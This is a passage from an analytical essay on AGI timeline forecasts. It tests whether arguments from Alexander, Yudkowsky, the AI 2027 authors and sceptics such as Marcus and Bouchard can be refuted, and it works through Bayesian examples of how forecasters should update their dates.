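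At the end of the essay, he argues that companies have little reason to risk a new method while LLMs still improve with scale. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then for progress to resume where it left off, at the same rate. He therefore thinks the best forecast is to extend the present trend, whether or not LLMs can reach AGI.

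This argument comes closest to being unfalsifiable, because the forecast is the same whether LLMs succeed or fail. It can still be tested, because "a few months" is a definite prediction. If LLMs stop improving and progress resumes within a year, Alexander will look very perceptive. If two or three years pass and none of the waiting proposals has worked, his account of how paradigms replace each other is probably wrong, and the forecast date should be much later.

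### Either current methods succeed or something replaces them

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument five years earlier, against a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computing power training "transformative AI" would take, and then when that much would be affordable. According to Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, her report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

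Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and several forecasters, one called "OpenPhil". He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. He thought Cotra could chart only the first with any confidence. As knowledge accumulates, he argued, people will find methods that need less computing power, and three decades is enough time for major paradigm shifts in a busy field. Cotra's calculation could therefore be wrong and AGI still arrive before 2050, either around 2040 by a route she didn't describe or around 2025 by something like current methods.

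Alexander calls this a disjunction, in which either deep learning succeeds quickly or someone invents a replacement in the meantime. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he judges that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has come, but that the argument for dates before 2050 was "basically on the mark" because deep learning has advanced so fast. AGI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing the argument with today's forecasts, and we don't yet know how accurate Cotra's own forecast will be.

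An either-or argument has a respectable advantage, since it can be right in more than one way. But it still loses when one of the ways closes. Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 30% chance of producing AGI by some date. If they fail, she gives a new paradigm a 15% chance of doing it by the same date. Her overall probability is:

P(AGI by the date) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.405

If she learns that current methods will not get there, the first term disappears and her probability falls from about 40% to 15%. A new paradigm is as promising as before, but it contributed only about 10 percentage points to the original forecast. If she would still give 40% after such a failure, she must now believe that a new paradigm has a 40% chance, and her present figure should be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58%, not 40%.

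A third possibility is that current methods fail and nothing replaces them in time. People tend to miss it when the argument is phrased as "either/or". In the example, its probability is 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%.

Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty in his own dialogue. His imagined opponent suggests that Cotra's calculation provides a soft upper bound, because if her route to AGI would work, better ideas could only make AGI come sooner. This would have made the either-or argument very strong, but Yudkowsky didn't accept that her route would work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would level off not far beyond GPT-3. The opponent replies that if the route might fail, Cotra's date could be too early as well as too late, so Yudkowsky can't call it a predictable overestimate.

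Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and split his claim in two. He now said that the biological comparison gives very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that Cotra's dates looked too late given his own view of AI. This position is easier to defend but weaker, because the failure of her method no longer supports an early date, which has to rest on his other reasons.

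The opponent also applies the argument to an older forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Applied at the time, Yudkowsky's reasoning seems to imply that engineers would find a more efficient method than imitating biology, and so would reach AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and recalls wearing a "Singularity 2005" T-shirt as a young man. He answers that the right response to Moravec was "I don't know", because more efficient methods help only once somebody has found them.

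Much therefore depends on how likely AGI is if LLMs disappoint. One commenter in a discussion of AI timelines complained that everyone seemed to expect AGI "in a decade or so" even if the current wave of progress fizzled, and called this a cached belief, one that people repeat without checking whether the reasons still hold. The commenter argued that very short timelines became popular only because LLMs succeeded, so that reason disappears if LLMs fail. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one, so a few years of impressive chatbots do not show that we are one insight away from AGI.

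Another participant gave an argument that doesn't depend on LLMs. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime (about 3 × 10²³ operations) cost around $200,000 at the time, and would cost perhaps $30,000 five years later. Researchers can now afford many experiments at a scale that was out of reach for most of AI's history. If AGI needs about that much computation plus the right idea, the idea should become easier to find.

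The commenter asked why a single lifetime's computation should be the benchmark, when evolution used vastly more to produce the brain. The reply was that evolution is extremely wasteful, though evolution's computation deserves some weight. Someone else added that people acquire most of their abilities during their own lives, which would make the lifetime figure the better guide.

The participant who had brought up the cost of computing then said that he did not expect AGI within a decade if progress fizzled. He put the chance at about 20%, depending on how it fizzled. The commenter was no longer sure that the two of them disagreed. A 20% chance is large enough to worry about, but anyone who had forecast 50% for the decade would have to cut that forecast by more than half. The complaint about cached beliefs is therefore justified against people who would keep their old date, but not against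 those who would lower their probability and still take the risk seriously.

### Curves that outrun the distance

A forecast can also become insensitive to the failings of present systems because of the growth curve it assumes. The first timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had this problem. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than people do. The two main forecasters each put about 40% probability on exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, and about 40% on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

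In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model and its code. His most important point needs only a geometric series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. The critic accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be useful over a short period. But he showed that, well before it breaks down, this one has the strange consequence that a system starting much further from the goal arrives only slightly later.

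If one system needs 10 doublings to reach the required horizon and another needs 16, they take 29.3 and 36.7 months on the superexponential curve, about 7 months apart. On a plain exponential with the same 4.5-month doubling time, the six extra doublings would take 27 months.

These numbers are close to the ones in the model, which started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. One of the two forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work, which is ten doublings away. The other, Eli Lifland, chose ten years, a little over 16 doublings away. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times longer, but on this curve it is reached little more than half a year later.

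One Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The roughly 36 extra doublings add about 15 months on the curve alone, compared with more than 13 years on a plain exponential.

On this branch of the model, the present ability of AI systems hardly affects the forecast date, so evidence that they are worse than we thought hardly affects it either. A forecaster who uses this curve could learn that today's time horizons are 64 times shorter than METR measured and make the date only months later. No one intended the model to respond so little to such evidence.

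People who use the curve, however, commit to a prediction about growth that they can check. The next table shows both curves, each starting at 15 minutes.

| Months after the start | Horizon, plain exponential | Horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 44 | about 220 hours | about 9 million working years |

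After one year, the two curves are too close to tell apart with noisy measurements. After two years they differ almost fourfold, and after three it is obvious whether the superexponential curve is right. The argument can therefore be refuted, mainly by showing that doublings have stopped getting faster. The shortcomings of present systems are barely evidence against it.

The best reason the model's defenders had for expecting such a curve is that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems to take less new skill than going from one day to two. The original write-up also cited faster growth in METR's data since 2024. The critic replied that a recent speed-up is weak support for one particular curve, and that there was no evidence that AI systems find long tasks easier in the way people might. To show how poorly the data distinguish between curves, he fitted two three-parameter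 curves to METR's eleven data points. They fitted almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

He also faulted how the model accounted for AI's help with AI research. The model applied a separate speed-up to both curves, so even its "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. Projected backwards, this speed-up implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

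In response to the critique, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo agreed to correct several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, based on shorter delays before companies release their models, after the critic showed that it supported the opposite conclusion, if anything. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They called their forecast the best available, "unfortunately", and challenged others to do better. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median much, but Lifland later corrected this, saying that the resulting changes might well move it significantly.

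The forecasters could also defend their forecast by pointing to their other method, which they preferred. It stopped the extrapolation at a lower threshold and then added separate estimates for the remaining steps, so the curve's shape mattered less. The critic didn't think this method was any better founded, because the forecasters had simply guessed most of those estimates.

Lifland's revised model, released around the time of the critique, treated the 10% reduction as uncertain. In most of its simulations, growth began as exponential and became superexponential only at some longer horizon. In his preferred version, the median date for the superhuman coder moved to 2030, about two years later than before. The critic thought there was even less support for this delayed switch to superexponential growth. AI's help with research couldn't explain it, since the model counted that separately,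 and neither could the recent speed-up, since the new curve began as an ordinary exponential.

METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic has since provided better evidence for acceleration. It favours some kind of faster-than-exponential growth, but not specifically a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A forecaster who proposes such a curve still has to explain why each doubling should be easier than the last.

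### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about what we can learn from the absence of clear signs. People often quote it alongside the arguments above, but unlike them, it doesn't give a reason to expect AGI soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quoted his conclusion in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that people can act despite their uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much.

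The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish, and that AGI will have no equivalent. In his view, there may be signs that AGI is near, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

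His evidence comes from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. If the people closest to success could not foresee it, others in their field were unlikely to. Experts will say "I don't see how to build this" whether the invention is fifty years away or two, so the statement is poor evidence for either.

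The absence of an agreed sign that AGI is near is very weak evidence that AGI is distant, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing no such sign today if AGI is ten years away or less, and a 99% chance if it is further off. A forecaster who starts at 30% for AGI within ten years should then lower that estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.693), or 28%.

Saying "there will be no warning, so it could be next year" rebuts a bad argument for a late date but gives no evidence that AGI is near. The forecaster in the example should therefore end up at 28%, not 35%. Yudkowsky noted that people had also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades away, and he denied that anyone could time AGI with confidence more than a year or two ahead. By that standard, a confident prediction in 2017 that AGI would arrive by 2030 would have been as unjustified as one for 2080.

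The essay does support preparing early. If the agreed sign that AGI is near may never come, people who wait for it before starting safety work may never start. But this argument for preparing early depends only on the harm of starting late and a modest probability that AGI comes soon, so it would also apply to someone whose median forecast is 2060.

One weakness is the choice of examples. Flight and nuclear fission are famous because they succeeded soon after experts had doubted them. To judge how informative expert doubt is, we would also have to count the inventions that experts correctly called distant and those that enthusiasts called close but that never came. Moravec's forecast for 2010 belongs in the second group. Yudkowsky can reply that he needs to claim only that experts feel much the same whether an invention is close or distant. Two or three cases make this plausible, but they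 aren't enough to establish whether the right figure in the example is 90% or 60%. With 60%, the forecast would fall from 30% to about 21%, which is no longer a negligible drop.

The absence of a particular sign can also be much stronger evidence that AGI is not near than the absence of any agreed alarm. If a forecaster expects AI systems to do most of the research at AI companies in the last years before AGI, not seeing such systems is a reason to forecast a later date. The essay's argument does not excuse a failed prediction of that kind.

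Yudkowsky also predicted how the debate itself would go, with mixed results so far. He expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep mocking the alarm until the end, but Demis Hassabis, who heads one, now expects AGI soon. He also expected that even then, sceptics would be pointing out that no AI system wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have already made the second complaint hard to defend. The surveys described earlier show that he has so far been right that people would keep disagreeing. If nearly everyone came to agree that AGI was five years away, and it then arrived roughly on time, his main claim would be wrong.

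The most useful part of Yudkowsky's essay may be a question he had asked a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within the two years. Within a few months, a paper reported results of up to 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote the essay, the forecast had a year left and had not been proved wrong.

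## Do sceptics of near-term AGI make claims that could be refuted?

Yudkowsky asked his panel to name an achievement that would count against their view, and only two panellists did. Sceptics can protect their view from evidence just as well as the people they criticise. They can say that an AI system's failure on a test shows how limited the method is, then say that the test never measured intelligence once a later system passes it. A sceptic who does this lowers the probability of near-term AGI after a failure but leaves it unchanged after a success, which is inconsistent because a failure is evidence against near-term AGI only if a success would be evidence for it.

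### The AI effect

Computer scientists call this habit the AI effect, and people who object to it accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credited Larry Tesler with the "theorem" that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979) that each time a program succeeded at something, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking.

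Sceptics are sometimes right to reject a test after a machine passes it. Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching up to 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. People stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence because of how the program worked, and that reason would have applied equally if Deep Blue had narrowly lost.

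A sceptic can therefore fairly call a test a poor measure of general intelligence if the reason doesn't depend on whether the AI passed. The objection is more credible if the sceptic raised it before the result. The sceptic should also apply it to failures. If a high score is weak evidence for general intelligence, a low score is probably weak evidence against it, unless any general intelligence could surely pass the test, as with chess.

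ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, shows how this can go wrong. It is the successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, concluded that AI can't work out an unfamiliar game "at all".

The low March scores were weaker evidence against near-term AGI than they seemed. Designers want a test that current systems fail, so a new test will tend to produce low scores whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The speed at which scores then rise is more informative. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later the model scored 62.7% under the test's standard conditions. Anyone who took the March scores as evidence against near-term AGI should have taken this score as evidence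 for it.

### Claims with and without a date

Many sceptical claims have no date. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports an October 2025 speech in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models "deeply flawed imitators". He also argues that the gains from making them bigger have begun to fade.

"Language models will hit a wall" is as hard to refute as "AGI is coming soon", because the wall may always come later. "Language models are a dead end" can be refuted if it means that they can never become AGI, but only by a language model that people accept as AGI, which would also end the debate.

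A deadline makes such claims easier to test. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by the AI researcher Richard Sutton that language models will stay at the leading edge of AI for no more than about a decade. He would be wrong if they still led in the late 2030s. Sceptics have also proposed bets. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer offered one covering the following three years.

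Marcus has made dated predictions too. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks. Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film or mastering the basics of a new video game. Two need expert ability, for example writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

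Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of these tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor graded the prediction correct, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. The prediction wasn't very risky. An undated figure on the prediction market Manifold, in *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, put the chance of AI solving more than four in 2025 at 28%. If Marcus had been completely certain, an observer who trusted him and the market equally would have raised their trust in him only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.72), or 58%, after he succeeded.

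Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI system had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as of 3 September 2026. The judges have yet to rule.

Some of the tasks now look closer to being achieved. Zvi noted in *AI #190* that OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in October. In late November, he reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

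If that report holds up, the judges may well count the proof as a Nobel-calibre discovery, although the bet requires "little or no human involvement". The proof is also relevant to the task of turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, but passing that task requires success on all 20 of 20 papers.

Writing may still decide the bet, since Zvi finds that AI systems remain remarkably bad at it. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and it may fail both the Pulitzer-calibre books and the Oscar-calibre screenplays. Marcus would also win if AI managed seven of the ten, but that result would be weak support for the view that language models are merely flawed imitators. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, so a loss would damage his credibility much more than a win would improve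 it.

The programmer Taylor Lunt (2025) replied to the *AI 2027* scenario with *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a list of about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. None has a probability attached, but some are fairly easy to check. Lunt predicts that the market for AI companions will at least double, and that by July 2027 nobody will be able to use AI to make a 2025-quality computer game in a month. Other predictions depend heavily on who judges them. Lunt expects that "nothing particularly scary happens", but OpenAI has already dropped the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and some judges would call that scary.

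The list is still a good test because it rests on a theory. Lunt thinks language models are good at "shallow" thinking, meaning recall and step-by-step processing, and terrible at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. Lunt attributes this to their design. Information passes once through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) to produce each token, roughly a word, and the model then keeps nothing in working memory except the text so far. Lunt therefore expects language models to plateau, and AI to make no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident".

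Under this theory, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is exactly the kind of result language models can't produce. Lunt had explained in advance that success at the Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't count, because some school students can solve those problems in a few hours and the models have seen millions like them. That was a fair reason, but it doesn't apply to a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for more than 160 years. Unless Lunt says how to recognise an accident, the qualification "except by accident" can still be used to dismiss a proof.

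The prediction that AI would not be "meaningfully self-improving" also looks doubtful now that METR has estimated that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. The prediction that AI would still fail to write clever prose seems right so far.

Bouchard forecasts that on 1 January 2030 there will be no AGI and that AGI "will still not be imminent". Given a definition of AGI, anyone can check the first claim on that date, but the second will take longer to check because only later events can show whether AGI was imminent.

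In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Suppose an observer gives equal trust to this forecast and to another of 10%. If AGI arrives in that time, the observer's trust in Bouchard's forecast should fall from 50% to about 1%. If it doesn't, that trust should rise only to about 53%. The outcome could therefore be strong evidence against Bouchard's forecast, but only weak evidence for it.

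Bouchard's definition of AGI makes the forecast harder to refute because it requires a system to learn from as little data as people need. One reader objected that machines could automate all human work without learning so efficiently. Bouchard replied that work constantly involves new situations, which such systems can't handle, and gave self-driving cars as an example. If the reader is right, AI could take over most jobs by 2030 without refuting the forecast.

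### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Bouchard has also listed evidence that would count against this view and weighted each item out of five. Two items got a five: language models that independently produce new and correct ideas, and significant progress on basic research problems such as generalisation, data efficiency and continual learning. Driverless cars with no human in the loop and profitable new uses of humanoid robots each got a four. Profitable AI applications that justify the level of investment, and a system that learns the video game StarCraft II without imitating people, each got a three.

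One reader answered that AI had already achieved the first five items "to substantial degrees", leaving out StarCraft. Bouchard objected, fairly, that nobody could say what this phrase meant, but parts of the list are just as vague. Bouchard had already explained that the item on profitable applications requires profits for the businesses that use AI, not the companies that sell it. Anthropic's revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to Zvi, therefore doesn't settle whether that item has been met.

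Progress has been greatest on the two items with the highest weight. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of better generalisation but not much evidence about continual learning. The mathematical work is relevant to the item about new ideas, and how much of it Alpoge did matters because Bouchard asked for ideas that a model reaches on its own.

How far should this move Bouchard? A weight out of five doesn't say, but the probabilities set a limit. Let H be AGI within the seven years and E be a language model producing original ideas by itself in that time. Since H can be true with or without E:

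P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H|E)

Bouchard put the probability of AGI, P(H), at no more than 0.1%, but also claimed to have "no idea" when AI would do original mathematics. Someone with no idea should presumably give it at least a 10% chance of happening within seven years. In that case P(H|E), the probability of AGI given that AI does original mathematics, is 1% at most. Bouchard could therefore see one of the two most important pieces of evidence on the list and still think the sceptical view was very probably right.

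Bouchard's October post expressed only about 95% confidence in the 0.1% figure. If the remaining 5% is assigned to a view that gives AGI a 10% chance, the overall probability is about 0.6%, and the limit rises to about 6%. So either the original forecast was too low or the item should have been scored below five.

A separate exchange shows that a sceptic can reject a test in advance and still be wrong about it. In late 2025 a reader asked Bouchard whether a score of 40% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would suggest that AI was approaching original mathematics. The best system then scored 18% on this set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Bouchard saw little connection, because language models had done well in written tests for years without producing an original idea. The reader replied that one could use this argument against any evidence short of AI doing the research. These problems,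 unlike IQ tests, were also supposed to resemble research.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% and has already helped solve long-standing open problems. Bouchard did not change the standard after the result. But if the autumn's proofs are correct, the benchmark was an early sign of original mathematics, as the reader expected.

Another sceptic, a writer on AI alignment who in 2023 gave AGI a 3–10% chance within ten to fifteen years, has explained why such tests are hard to name. He thinks language models lack the ability to form new concepts. When readers asked what output would surprise him, his clearest answer was an AI that formed new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. He also suggested training a model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, then seeing whether it could learn the idea from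 a few examples. He later called this example confused, because it wasn't clear how much related mathematics one would also have to remove.

He complains that someone could technically pass a test in an irrelevant way. If he said he would be surprised by a model that needs far less data, someone could train a small model on the internal workings of a large one, claim to have used hardly any data, and accuse him of changing his criteria when he objects. He points out that courts judge people's intentions without an exact test. That is a good reason to allow discretion in judging, but the judge has to be someone other than the sceptic.

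He did roughly accept one testable version, that within three years language models would produce no new concept that a field widely adopted. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis wouldn't by itself refute that prediction, and it came after the three years were up. The proof would still bear on his wider view if mathematicians started using new definitions from it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that when people look back in a couple of years to ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nothing that happened in 2026 could contradict this, because it is a guess about how people will see the matter later. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, without defining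 it. He had said the same months earlier, but then he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. People who say AGI is here can also change what counts as AGI, by lowering the standard.

Much of the argument concerned Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use OpenAI's memory tools to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

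The first score is the right one for comparing companies, and the second shows what Astra can do with its maker's tools. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly attributes the gap between the scores to the harness but understates the result. The adapter preserved the model's reasoning and didn't supply solutions. Even with the model's reasoning setting off, the score was 96.7%, so memory seems to have been the main limit. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

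ARC Prize didn't claim that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, also thinks the test measures only one part of intelligence, and he doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

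ARC Prize also reported that one of its own predictions had failed. Before the launch, its staff had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to work out a game, but Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. The staff could have left out the failed prediction and just repeated their warning about what the test measures.

Marcus denied that Astra was AGI. He called its success on ARC-AGI-3 impressive but not proof, said nobody knew how robust its abilities were, and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that Huang had not defined AGI and, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports, argued that Astra did not meet the conventional definitions.

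His main reasons predated the result. By February 2026, at least six months before Astra came out, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in their essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores don't establish general intelligence, and that AGI had always meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write a definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet. But Marcus had agreed to those tasks more than twenty months before Astra came out. Forrester's objection that some of the tasks describe something beyond AGI is stronger, since very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book. Because Marcus has both a definition and a list of tasks, he could apply whichever one the latest system fails.

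Marcus also claimed vindication. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact symbolic notes about the objects and rules in each game. The finding supports his view that such models are useful. But if a language model learned to build them without a separate symbolic component, that counts against the idea that language models are a dead end. Marcus acknowledged that outsiders don't know how Astra works, so his claim is premature.

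Marcus could defend his prediction of "loads of problems" almost indefinitely, because it has no number or deadline. The ten tasks have both, and he has agreed with Brundage that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

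## When a forecaster moves the date, is it learning or evasion?

A deadline makes a forecast testable only if the forecaster keeps to it, and people who forecast AGI often change theirs. Even an honest forecaster has to move her date as time passes, though critics see repeated postponement as proof that she can never be shown wrong. To tell learning from evasion, we need to know how much an honest forecaster's date should move.

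### How far the date should move by itself

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. She thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, about 13%. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median is again five years away, at the end of 2032. Each further year without AGI will move her median a year later, even though her estimate of the yearly chance stays the same.

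Under the Lindy rule, which Alexander applied to new paradigms, each uneventful year moves the median two years later, because the wait is also evidence that progress is slow. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive within ten years, and considers every year equally likely, moves hers by only six months.

In all these cases, the probability of AGI by the original deadline must fall. With a constant yearly chance, a 50% chance within five years becomes, after one uneventful year:

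1 − 0.5^(4/5) ≈ 0.43

The table follows two forecasters who both start with a median of 2031.

| No AGI by the end of | Median, constant chance | Chance by end of 2031 | Median, Lindy rule | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | 50% | 2031 | 50% |
| 2027 | 2032 | 43% | 2033 | 40% |
| 2028 | 2033 | 34% | 2035 | 30% |
| 2029 | 2034 | 24% | 2037 | 20% |
| 2030 | 2035 | 13% | 2039 | 10% |

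Evidence of progress can offset the fall. To return to 50% after the first year, the forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance needs evidence that is about 1.35 times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2031 as if it won't. To still be at 50% at the end of 2030, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of almost 7. A few years of striking progress could supply that, but she should be able to say what the evidence was. A critic will therefore learn more by asking how likely she now thinks AGI is by her old date than by asking for her new date.

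### A test for too much movement

Forecasters can also change their minds too often. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the square of each change in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

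The proof needs only the conservation of expected evidence. If p₀ is today's probability and p₁ tomorrow's, the expected value of p₁ is p₀. Therefore:

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

The right-hand side is today's uncertainty minus the uncertainty she expects tomorrow. The same holds for any number of steps added together.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3, up to 0.6 and back to 0.3 again. She has made four changes of 0.3, and their squares add up to 0.36. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), is still 0.21, the same as when she started. For a rational forecaster who starts at 0.3 and eventually learns the answer, the squared changes add up to only 0.21 on average.

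But the theorem is about averages, and an honest forecaster can be unlucky. Starting at 30%, she can reach 60% at most half the time, because otherwise her average later probability would exceed 30%. By the same reasoning, she can fall back from 60% to 30% at most four times in seven. The chance of going from 30% to 60% and back twice is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.57 × 0.5 × 0.57, or about 8%. Such a record is suspicious in one person, but if a dozen honest people publish forecasts, one of them could easily have one, and critics will quote it.

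Some movement is just noise. A forecaster who commented on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) first placed his views between those of two colleagues, then checked his own numbers more closely and corrected himself. He said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". The test rightly counts such changes as excess movement, but they are a different fault from evasion.

Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. Someone asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make its forecasters more certain about when the automated coder will arrive. The reply on its blog was that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that their uncertainty could easily increase instead. If progress disappoints, for example, the remaining probability spreads over more distant years.

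### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Few forecasters have published as full a record as the AI Futures Project. The whole team's median for AGI was never 2027, though many people believe that its members predicted that year and then backed away. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing the *AI 2027* scenario. His median had moved later by the time they published it, but the whole team still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of rewriting.

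The most likely year can come well before the median if the forecaster thinks AGI might take decades. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The project accepts part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently. This table gives its two main forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

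| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

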